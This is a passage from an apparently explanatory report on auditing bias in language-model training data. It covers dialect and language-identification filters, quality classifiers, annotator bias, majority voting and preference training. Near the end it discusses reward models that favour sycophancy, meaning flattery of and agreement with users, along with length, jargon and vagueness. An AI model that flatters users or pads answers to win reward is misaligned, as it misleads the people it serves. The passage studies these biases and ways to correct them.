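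Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so a larger share of ordinary removals may be justified.

### How often dialect detectors are wrong

Dodge's and Deas's teams both used a program from 2016 to identify African American English (AAE). Its makers trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with census data on race. It measures how much a text resembles tweets from areas where many Black people live, not whether the text follows AAE grammar.

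Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of AAE to check pages from C4 that the program labelled as AAE. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages the program gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9, where it should have been most reliable. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and one was a religious text in Hawaiian Creole.

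If each probability band counts in proportion to its size, about 42% of the pages above 0.5 really contained AAE features. That percentage is the program's precision. Its recall is the share of all AAE pages that it finds. An auditor who knows both can correct a reported share:

$$\text{true share} = \text{reported share} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

At a precision of 0.42, C4's estimated share of AAE pages would fall from 0.07% to 0.03% if the program found every AAE page, and to 0.06% if it found half of them. The speakers saw only pages the program had flagged, so their answers can't be used to estimate its recall.

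The removal rate is uncertain for the same reason. Suppose that 40% of the flagged pages were really in AAE, and that the blocklist removed 42% of all flagged pages. If it removed 30% of the false hits, it must have removed 60% of the real AAE pages. If it removed 60% of the false hits, perhaps because they were full of explicit song titles, it removed only 15% of the real AAE pages. To settle this, an auditor would need AAE speakers to label random pages from both the kept and the removed text, including pages the program didn't flag.

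Even when a page's dialect features are identified correctly, its writer may not speak the dialect. The annotators judged that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were probably not written by native speakers. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a person, and some were from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things.

### Language identification

To build an English collection, developers use a program that estimates the probability that each page is in English, then discard pages below a cut-off. C4's cut-off was 0.99. FineWeb's is 0.65, and *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass it. A higher cut-off removes more non-English text, but also more English that differs from the examples the program learned from.

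Lucy and colleagues tested four of these programs on the websites in their study. They started with pages that one of the programs had already rated as more likely English than not, so their results leave out the worst losses. Even among these pages, CLD2 removed those associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as those associated with Northern Europe. All four programs gave their lowest scores to pages associated with Asia, even after the researchers adjusted for topic and length.

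They found two causes. The programs mistook English for another language when it contained many names of foreign people, products or places. Other pages did mix languages, such as by giving the same text in English and Chinese. A program that gives the whole page one score can discard good English because of nearby text in another language.

A page may also end up in the wrong collection if its language is closely related to another. *CHALIS* (2026) gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. One of the most common errors in web collections is mistaking a smaller language for a larger relative. Newer methods help, but dialects remain difficult. On a 2024 test with close varieties, *What Language is This?* (2026) raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) from 0.53 to 0.72.

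### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier is a program that learns to distinguish "good" text from ordinary web pages. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as the good examples, and a random sample of Common Crawl as the ordinary ones. New pages score higher the more their wording resembles the good examples, so the choice of examples determines what counts as quality.

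In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because the writers are of similar age and each school's location links its newspaper to census data. The filter gives each article a probability of being "high quality", and the researchers estimated how a newspaper's average probability varied with the area around its school.

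Papers scored higher in urban areas, in places with more graduates and more expensive homes, and at larger schools. Each effect was modest. Scores rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, and by the same amount with each 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. But the effects add up. Based on the study's coefficients, a paper in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 would score about 13 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 15% have degrees and homes cost $100,000. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a school's location doesn't predict its score well.

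Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. The filter also did not measure some things readers might call quality. It scored reliable and unreliable news sources about the same, and it gave low scores to Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays. For English exam essays, the assigned question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did.

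In *AboutMe*, pages' scores depended on which texts the classifier was given as examples of good writing. Classifiers that used pages linked from Reddit or Wikipedia gave high scores to news sites, while one trained on Wikipedia itself gave high scores to pages about research and film. When Lucy and colleagues used a filter like GPT-3's to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, it discarded a third of those by home inspectors. In general, pages from less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. However, the researchers found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output, so the pattern that Gururangan and colleagues found within the United States may not hold between countries. Individuals also scored higher than organisations, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

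A filter's method, as well as its training examples, affects which pages it removes. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes filters that discard pages to which a small language model trained on Wikipedia gives a low probability. In *AboutMe*, a filter of this kind ranked topics much as an English-identification program did, and only loosely agreed with the classifier trained on Wikipedia.

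### FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

Newer quality classifiers learn from different examples. For FineWeb-Edu, a Llama 3 model rated pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a smaller program learned to predict the ratings. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The classifier for another collection, DCLM, selects text that resembles instructions and their answers.

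AAE is even rarer in these collections than in C4. According to Deas and colleagues, it makes up 0.18% of pages in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.01% in DCLM. In FineWeb-Edu, the program found 15,907 AAE pages among 1.8 billion, or 0.0009%, so the educational filter cut the dialect's share to about a thirtieth of its level in FineWeb. Part of this drop must be due to topic, because such a filter would also discard song lyrics and casual chat in standard English.

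Deas and colleagues scored equal numbers of AAE and standard pages from RedPajama-v2 with 16 language, toxicity and quality filters. Thirteen filters gave the AAE pages lower scores. But the AAE pages were about a third shorter, and many quality classifiers reward length, so length may explain part of the difference. Some of these pages may also not have been AAE, because the researchers selected them using a detector probability of at least 0.8, and fewer than a third of the C4 pages in that range contained AAE features.

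Surprisingly, two of the three filters that did not penalise the AAE pages had used Wikipedia as an example of good text. Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, so these filters may have favoured pages that named rappers. Newer collections clearly contain little AAE, but the evidence that their filters penalise its grammar is weaker.

Classifiers can also pick up features their makers never considered. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), researchers used short texts as the good examples, and the classifier learned to give short texts higher scores. The preference disappeared only when they matched the ordinary pages to the good examples in length. Auditors can use the same method to check for a dialect preference, by comparing pages of similar length and topic.

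### The case for filtering

Developers use these filters because they improve average performance. In *Organize the Web* (2025), the FineWeb-Edu filter raised average test accuracy from 51.6% to 54.2%. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, cite earlier work in which a model trained on filtered text matched one trained on unfiltered text with as little as a tenth of the data. Unfiltered web crawls also contain a great deal of useless spam and boilerplate.

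The average depends on which tests are included, though. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu did better than DCLM on exam-style questions and worse on two tests of everyday reasoning. Deas and colleagues argue that the standard tests are unlikely to contain AAE, so a model could get worse at understanding the dialect without scoring lower.

Developers may also be able to keep much of the benefit without such a strict classifier. *Organize the Web* reports that choosing the same mix of topics and formats as FineWeb-Edu, without scoring individual pages, produced up to 84% of the improvement. This would let developers keep more dialect writing within each topic. The approach worked much less well for DCLM.

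The best regional evidence in favour of filtering comes from Sabolčec and colleagues. They translated pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained new classifiers to predict those scores from the original pages. Models trained on the selected text did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge than models trained with existing methods. But the researchers kept the top 10% of pages in each language separately, so the filter could not favour one language over another. They did not select separately by dialect, and tests of regional knowledge don't measure how well a model understands the way people in a region write.

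*SLAyiNG* (2025) studied slang used in queer communities and found that terms with low scores from Dolma's quality filter were also harder for a model trained on Dolma to predict. Toxicity scores, which are used to filter out offensive text, were not significantly related to how hard a term was to predict. This suggests that quality filters may exclude more of this slang than toxicity filters do. But rare words may get low quality scores and be hard to predict simply because they are rare. To separate the effect of the filter from the effect of rarity, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the filter.

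## Checking who labels the data and what they bring to it

People supply many of the labels that toxicity filters, quality classifiers and reward models learn from. Whether annotators mark a post as toxic depends on the post, the instructions, what the screen shows about the writer, and their own sense of what is rude. If most annotators share a blind spot, hiring more people like them will not remove it.

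### Recruitment, instructions and context

Recruitment can go wrong even when it looks careful. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had native speakers label them as sexist or not. In a first pilot they screened people only by country of residence, and some of the labels differed markedly from the rest. They then required the matching nationality and country of birth as well. Even then, each dialect had only three annotators, two men and one woman, who labelled every comment in it. All were aged between 20 and 31, so we can't tell from the labels how older Moroccans, for example, would have judged the same comments.

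Instructions determine what a label means. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) distinguishes a prescriptive view, in which each item has one correct label, from a descriptive view, which allows several valid readings. Bazaid and Zubiaga's guidelines were largely prescriptive. They defined sexism, described eight types, and listed five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist. An annotator who thought patronising praise was harmless still had to label it as sexist. Other projects ask annotators for their own reaction, so "offensive" can mean that a comment breaks a rule in one dataset and that it offended the annotator in another. The answer scale matters too. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite evidence that people disagree more on fine-grained scales than on yes-or-no questions.

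Annotators also often see a text without knowing who wrote it or to whom. A greeting between friends can then look like an insult.

### How a majority vote erases a minority

Suppose ten annotators, three of whom speak African American English (AAE), label 200 posts as offensive or harmless. All ten agree on 160 posts. Each of the other 40 contains an AAE phrase that the three speakers recognise as friendly and the other seven take as an insult. All 40 are therefore labelled offensive by a vote of 7 to 3, and the finished dataset doesn't record that the three AAE speakers disagreed every time.

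The usual quality checks would not reveal the problem. Two randomly chosen annotators agree on 91% of labels across the whole set, which looks excellent. Each AAE speaker matches the final label on only 80% of the posts, while the other annotators match it on all of them. A developer who dismisses annotators with a match rate below 85% would lose the only three who understood the phrase.

Larger panels make the problem worse because AAE speakers are less likely to be the majority. If 30% of a large pool speaks AAE and the developer draws a random panel for each post, AAE speakers will be the majority on 22% of panels of three, 16% of panels of five and under 2% of panels of 25. The developer could instead send AAE posts to AAE speakers, or at least publish the individual votes so that users of the data can see the 7–3 split.

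Bazaid and Zubiaga published each annotator's votes. Their annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. One member of the Moroccan panel labelled 33% of comments sexist, while another labelled 55% sexist. Carelessness probably doesn't explain these differences, because every annotator got at least 95% of a set of clear-cut test comments right. However, those comments don't test judgement on borderline cases.

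OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and a small Arabic model fine-tuned on the majority labels had similar F1 scores, at 0.80 and 0.77, but they tended to make different errors. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many comments, including religious advice on modesty, while the small model missed implicit sexism. Both models made more errors on comments that had divided the annotators.

### AAE in toxicity labels

The best-known study of dialect bias in labels is *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019). It examined two collections of tweets often used to train hate-speech filters, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. The team estimated dialect with the 2016 program that Dodge's and Deas's teams later applied to web pages. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely annotators were to have labelled it "offensive" in the smaller collection (correlation 0.42)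 or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen. The first classifier flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in White-aligned English. The second classifier flagged as abusive 26.0% and 4.5% of the tweets that annotators had not labelled abusive. These errors contradict the annotators' own labels, so they add to any bias in the labels themselves. The first classifier also flagged tweets by people who had reported being African American about 1.5 times as often as tweets by White people.

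The correlations alone don't prove that annotators misjudged AAE. The smaller collection came from a search for terms in a hate-speech database, which probably brought in many AAE tweets containing reclaimed slurs. Sap and colleagues also had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

Their trial avoids this problem, because the tweets stayed the same and only the information about them changed. Three separate groups of workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. The first group saw only the text. The researchers told the second group each tweet's likely dialect and asked them to treat it as a clue to the writer's race. They asked the third group to consider the writer's likely race directly.

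| Information given to workers | AAE tweets rated as offensive to someone |
|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% |
| Likely race | 30.1% |

When workers judged whether a tweet offended them personally, only the information about race made a significant difference. Three quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The trial shows that missing context changes labels, but AAE speakers would have to rate the same tweets to establish which labels are right.

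### Annotators' beliefs

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and then answer questions about their own politics and beliefs. Five posts were in African American English (AAE), five were hostile to Black people, and five contained swear words.

The strongest results were for the hostile posts. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also rated AAE posts as slightly more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, which is about a third for the hostile posts and under 1% for the AAE posts.

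In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives gave AAE posts higher scores for both offensiveness and racism. But many of these posts could also contain swear words, which conservatives in the first study had found more offensive, so the dialect may explain only part of the difference.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English (AAE). The study could have missed a modest difference, because only 13% of the larger group of annotators was Black and that group rated only five AAE posts. Still, recruiting by race alone may not fix dialect bias. Hiring annotators who know the dialect, or explaining it to those who don't, addresses the problem more directly.

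Sap and colleagues also compared annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw. For the hostile posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the team describes this comparison as a pilot.

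### Tired and distressed annotators

The same person can judge the same item differently from one day to the next, even though beliefs are fairly stable. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time.

Such changes become a bias only if something, such as working conditions, pushes many annotators in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to look for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training used for InstructGPT). Suppose that raters normally prefer answer A with probability *p*₀, that a fraction *f* of ratings come from people under strain, and that strain changes the probability by δ. The average is then

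$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

If a fifth of ratings come from strained raters, and strain shifts their ratings 15 percentage points toward one side, an even split becomes 53 to 47 no matter how many ratings the company collects.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their ratings carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. A company that treated them as 1,000 independent opinions would be far too confident in the result.

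Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that distressed raters favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They have no data from raters yet, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, whose work is related but different. Their proposed audit would use timestamps and rater identities to check whether preferences drift during a session or after many distressing prompts. If preferences stayed stable after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions, that would count against the idea.

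*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports drift among three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Working speed didn't predict disagreement.

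The later batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester, so tiredness is plausible. But the early batches were also the ones the students labelled at nearly the same time, and they may have talked while working side by side. The strain hypothesis also requires the annotators' labels to shift together, but the study shows them diverging.

Repeating some items without telling annotators and presenting items in random order are two easy precautions that help. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, did both. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator kept the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. One of them labelled 5.6% of recent examples "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. Because the order was random, this drift affected all groups of papers alike, so comparisons between groups were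 more reliable than the overall rate. An auditor comparing dialects should likewise mix AAE and standard texts within each session.

### Estimating a bias for each rater

With enough overlapping ratings, an auditor can estimate how much each rater favours a particular feature. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) build this into training in *BA-DPO*, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). They assume that rater *k* chooses answer *a* over answer *b* with probability

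$$P_k(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(q_a - q_b + \theta_k(g_a - g_b)\big)$$

Here *q* is an answer's quality, and *g* is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The number θ<sub>k</sub> is the rater's bias towards the feature, and σ converts a score difference into a probability. Ordinary DPO assumes that every θ<sub>k</sub> is zero.

The ratings can't determine these biases completely. Imagine pairs of answers with the same content, one in Standard American English (SAE) and one in AAE. Rater A picks the SAE answer 73% of the time and Rater B 88% of the time, which correspond to score differences of 1 and 2. Each row below explains these choices equally well:

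| Quality credited to SAE | Rater A's bias towards SAE | Rater B's bias towards SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the whole preference counts as prejudice. In the last row, SAE is better, so Rater B is fair and Rater A is biased towards AAE. The ratings show that B favours SAE by one point more than A does, but not how much an unbiased rater would favour it. Ferrara and colleagues prove the general result that adding any constant to the quality of every answer with the feature, and subtracting it from every rater's bias, leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. More ratings from the same people would therefore not separate quality from bias.

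Someone therefore has to declare that a feature is not part of quality and decide how often it should appear. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature as frequent as it was before preference training, which preserves any bias the model already had. A developer can also set a target, such as equal shares. Few people would object to calling a preference for answers that end with a woman's name a bias. Length and dialect are less clear, because a longer answer is sometimes better and a user may have asked for formal business English.

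In a test with 60 simulated raters, most of whom favoured answers signed with certain names, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that ordinary DPO produced. Its estimates of the individual raters' biases had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true values. With 227 real raters who liked long answers, it removed about half of the added length. Assuming the same bias for every rater worked about as well as estimating one for each, because the model isn't told who is rating and can only learn what the raters have in common. Finding the few most biased raters may therefore do little to reduce the model's bias if all the raters share a milder form of it.

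The method removes only the features a developer declares, and Ferrara and colleagues have not yet tested it on dialect. Their proof also requires raters to be linked by shared comparisons, so it doesn't cover data with only one rater per comparison. They advise treating the estimates as personal data, since each one is a claim about a person's prejudices.

### Models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a particular version of this task, in which a model estimates what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. They split the result into four parts:

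$$\text{estimate} = \text{group's true average} + \text{coverage error} + \text{conversion error} + \text{noise}$$

Coverage error comes from a poor picture of who is in the group, and conversion error comes from turning that picture into the wrong judgement. For example, an older person guessing how young people would react to the slang word "slay" makes a coverage error if they think only of the few young people they know. They make a conversion error if they remember hearing a young person say it but take it as violent when it was praise.

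If a model was trained on little text by a group, it needs better data, or people from that group should label the data instead. A different prompt may correct a conversion error. Amin and colleagues found that changing the prompt altered the error considerably. Letting models reason at length sometimes increased the error, because they stopped estimating how many people would object and started judging whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. The definition of sexism in GPT-5.6 Terra's prompt may have had a similar effect, leading it to flag so much advice on modesty.

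The researchers compared the models' estimates for 120 comments with direct ratings from at least 50 members of each group. One model estimate of women's average rating was about as accurate as the average of ratings from three to five women. An average of so few ratings is imprecise. If 30% of women find a comment toxic, the average of four yes-or-no ratings will typically be wrong by about 23 percentage points. In a separate dataset of conversations, the model's error grew as groups became more specific, and it was generally larger for smaller racial groups. People were also better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently. Models probably also have difficulty estimating the ratings of people who speak a dialect that is rare in the training text.

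*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested whether 17 models, all now outdated, label Bangla hate speech consistently when only the identity they are told to adopt changes, for example from male to female. Labels often changed with the identity and with the wording of the instructions, and larger models were not consistently better. The paper counts any label change caused by a change of identity as bias. But if men and women judge some comments differently, a model that imitates them accurately should also label those comments differently, so the test needs labels from real men and women for comparison.

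### Disagreement as error and as information

Older methods treat disagreement between annotators as error. They assume each item has one true label, estimate how reliable each annotator is, and give less weight to those who often differ from the rest. Removing some disagreement is reasonable, since people misclick, get tired and contradict themselves. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how people interpret the links between sentences, notes that some variation comes from annotators misunderstanding the text.

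Other researchers preserve disagreement as information by training models on the proportion of votes or on each annotator's labels separately. This would keep the 7–3 split among the ten annotators, but also the misclicks. In the Arabic study, training on proportions brought models closer to the annotators on disputed comments but further from them on unanimous ones.

NUTMEG, a method from Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), combines the two approaches by estimating a separate true label for each group of annotators and treating departures from it as noise. They tested it on 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of whom formed a minority that disagreed with the majority on some items. As the number of disputed items grew, majority voting and four older methods increasingly got the minority's view wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. NUTMEG also estimated annotators' reliability better. Its estimates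 had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for an older method that treated honest disagreement as poor work. However, the simulation had the structure NUTMEG assumes, with two known groups and no honest disagreement within either. If nobody recorded which annotators speak the dialect, developers could group them by how they label, as Ivey and colleagues suggest, but those groups might not match the dialect's speakers.

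The initial approach to a minority label should depend on the annotators' instructions. If they had to apply a written rule, the label may well be a mistake. If they were asked whether a post offended them, a consistent minority answer is a correct report of their reaction. Showing annotators some posts a second time without telling them helps to separate mistakes from real reactions, because a careless annotator's labels will change, while the three AAE speakers' labels will stay the same.

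Consistency doesn't make a judgement fair, though. Annotators with racist beliefs may be just as consistent when they rate hostile posts as harmless. A platform deciding whether to remove a post must still choose whose judgement to follow.

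## Tracing how raters' small preferences grow during training

If raters slightly prefer one kind of answer, the trained model may give it nearly every time. An auditor who sees this therefore can't assume the raters' preference was equally strong. The usual training procedure has a known mathematical solution, which shows how far a preference can grow.

### How a 60–40 preference becomes 95–5

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that raters choose A over B with probability

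$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the gap between their scores. If raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether each rater chooses A 60% of the time or 60% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B.

Post-training then looks for the model that maximises

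$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

The starting model is usually the fine-tuned version. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. The penalty weight β determines how much each unit of distance costs. If training finds the best possible solution, the probability of an answer *y* is

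$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims for the same solution. For two answers, the formula reduces to a rule about odds:

$$\text{tuned odds} = \text{starting odds} \times (\text{raters' odds})^{1/\beta}$$

In this example, a weight of 1 multiplies the starting odds by 1.5, and a weight of 0.2 multiplies them by 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6. The table shows how often the tuned model chooses A when raters prefer it by 60 to 40.

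| A's share in the starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| 30% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

The starting model matters as much as the raters do. In the last row, most raters prefer A, but with a weight of 1 the model still produces B more than 98% of the time. A tendency from pretraining can therefore persist even if most raters dislike it.

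Repeated training has the same effect as a lower weight. If a developer trains in five rounds with a weight of 1, starting each round from the previous round's model, each round multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds, so the result is the same as one round with a weight of 0.2. In practice, developers often stop before training reaches the best solution, so the real shift may be smaller than the formula predicts.

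### When the minority's answer disappears

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse because the model virtually ignores what a minority of raters prefer. With no penalty, the best solution is always to give the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters prefer it.

Even a perfect reward model does not prevent this, so better data about the raters would not solve the problem. The scores behind the table reproduce the 60–40 split exactly, but only one of the twelve results is 60%. If the starting model already chooses A 70% of the time, no penalty weight can bring it down to 60%, because a very high weight leaves it at 70% and any lower weight raises it.

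Suppose the ten annotators who split 7 to 3 over AAE phrases had been choosing between two answers. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer, then with a weight of 0.2 it would end up giving the one preferred by the three AAE speakers 1.4% of the time.

Whether this is a fault depends on the question. If A is correct and B is wrong, a model that always gives A is better than one that copies the raters' mistakes. If the raters disagree about taste or politics, the same training hides that disagreement.

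Xiao and colleagues looked for the conditions that lead to collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared the answers' probabilities. The starting model often gave one answer nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so two answers of different lengths can have very different probabilities even if they express the same opinion. The experiment shows that starting models often strongly favor one particular text over another, which is weaker evidence that they suppress minority opinions.

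Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the penalty for drifting from the starting model with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. In theory this reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. But the penalty had also kept the text fluent, and without it one tuned model only repeated the word "thank". They therefore applied the bonus only to answers to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. Compared with standard training, this reduced the gap between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

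### Length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Reward models can also fail to match what raters want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which here means flattering or agreeing with the user. The four reward models it studied were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

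For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and made pairs of answers that differed as little as possible in anything else. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two versions, rather than using the original, because any rewriting by GPT-4o might change an answer in other ways. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions were about research on language technology.

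Across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The presence of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so people slightly disliked these features overall while the models favoured them.

In a sample of the training data, annotators chose the list in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer had one. The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. This difference may not mean that training enlarged the preference, because the percentages come from different pairs. In the training data, answers with and without lists also differed in content and quality, which could hide a stronger preference for lists. People who judged the rewritten pairs preferred the lists about as often as the models did.

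The evidence is clearer for jargon. On the same rewritten pairs, people chose the version with more jargon 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. In the training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained any, perhaps because experts' answers tend to contain both technical terms and useful detail. The reward models may have learned from this to associate jargon with quality, while people comparing two versions of the same answer could see that the jargon added nothing.

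However, the models were closer to having no preference about jargon than to favoring it. If they had picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time, their choices would have differed from people's on about 49% of pairs. Their actual choices differed on just over half, so they had learned very little about when technical language puts readers off.

The pattern for length was similar. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. Models and people also disagreed on more than half of the vagueness pairs, with the models choosing the vague version about 61% of the time. That result has two weaknesses. The researchers knew what they were testing when they judged the pairs. Also, in the example they print, the vague answer is a list of short headings while the precise one is in paragraphs, so some of the models' apparent preference for vagueness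 could be a preference for lists.

An auditor should therefore show the same pairs of responses to people and to the reward model, because a model that scores lists higher is biased only if it favors them more than the people it stands in for do.

### Repairing the reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the five biases. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, so the answer with the feature always lost. They trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs. Its average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

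The features differ greatly, which the average does not show. In the table, a negative number means the reward models agreed with people more often after the repair.

| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
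| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the intervals for vagueness and jargon exclude zero. Agreement got slightly worse for lists, probably because the repair trained the models to penalize them even though people liked them.

Overcorrection also appears in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. A model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, padded or not. The oldest model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones chose it less often, probably because their developers had selected training data to remove the old preference for length.

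The same models also penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. OpenAI suspected the opposite bias in InstructGPT, whose raters were instructed to reward humility. A bias found in one reward model may therefore run in the opposite direction in another.

Fein and colleagues reduced several of these biases without retraining the reward model. To correct for length, they compared the model's internal activity on padded and short answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed it before the model calculated its score. This narrowed the score gap between padded and short answers, and average accuracy on a general test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Reward models may also give dialects lower scores or carry over values from their own pretraining, and correcting for length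 would not remove those biases.

### A preference for familiar text

Raters may also prefer an answer because it reads the way they expect. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting bias toward typical text in preference data "typicality bias", and argues that it is a major reason tuned models tell the same few jokes and stories.

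They measure how typical an answer is by its log-probability under a pretrained model, and add this to the reward:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y)$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model gives

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

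If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1 and answers that were already common become even more common. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes, nothing else in the formula offsets this.

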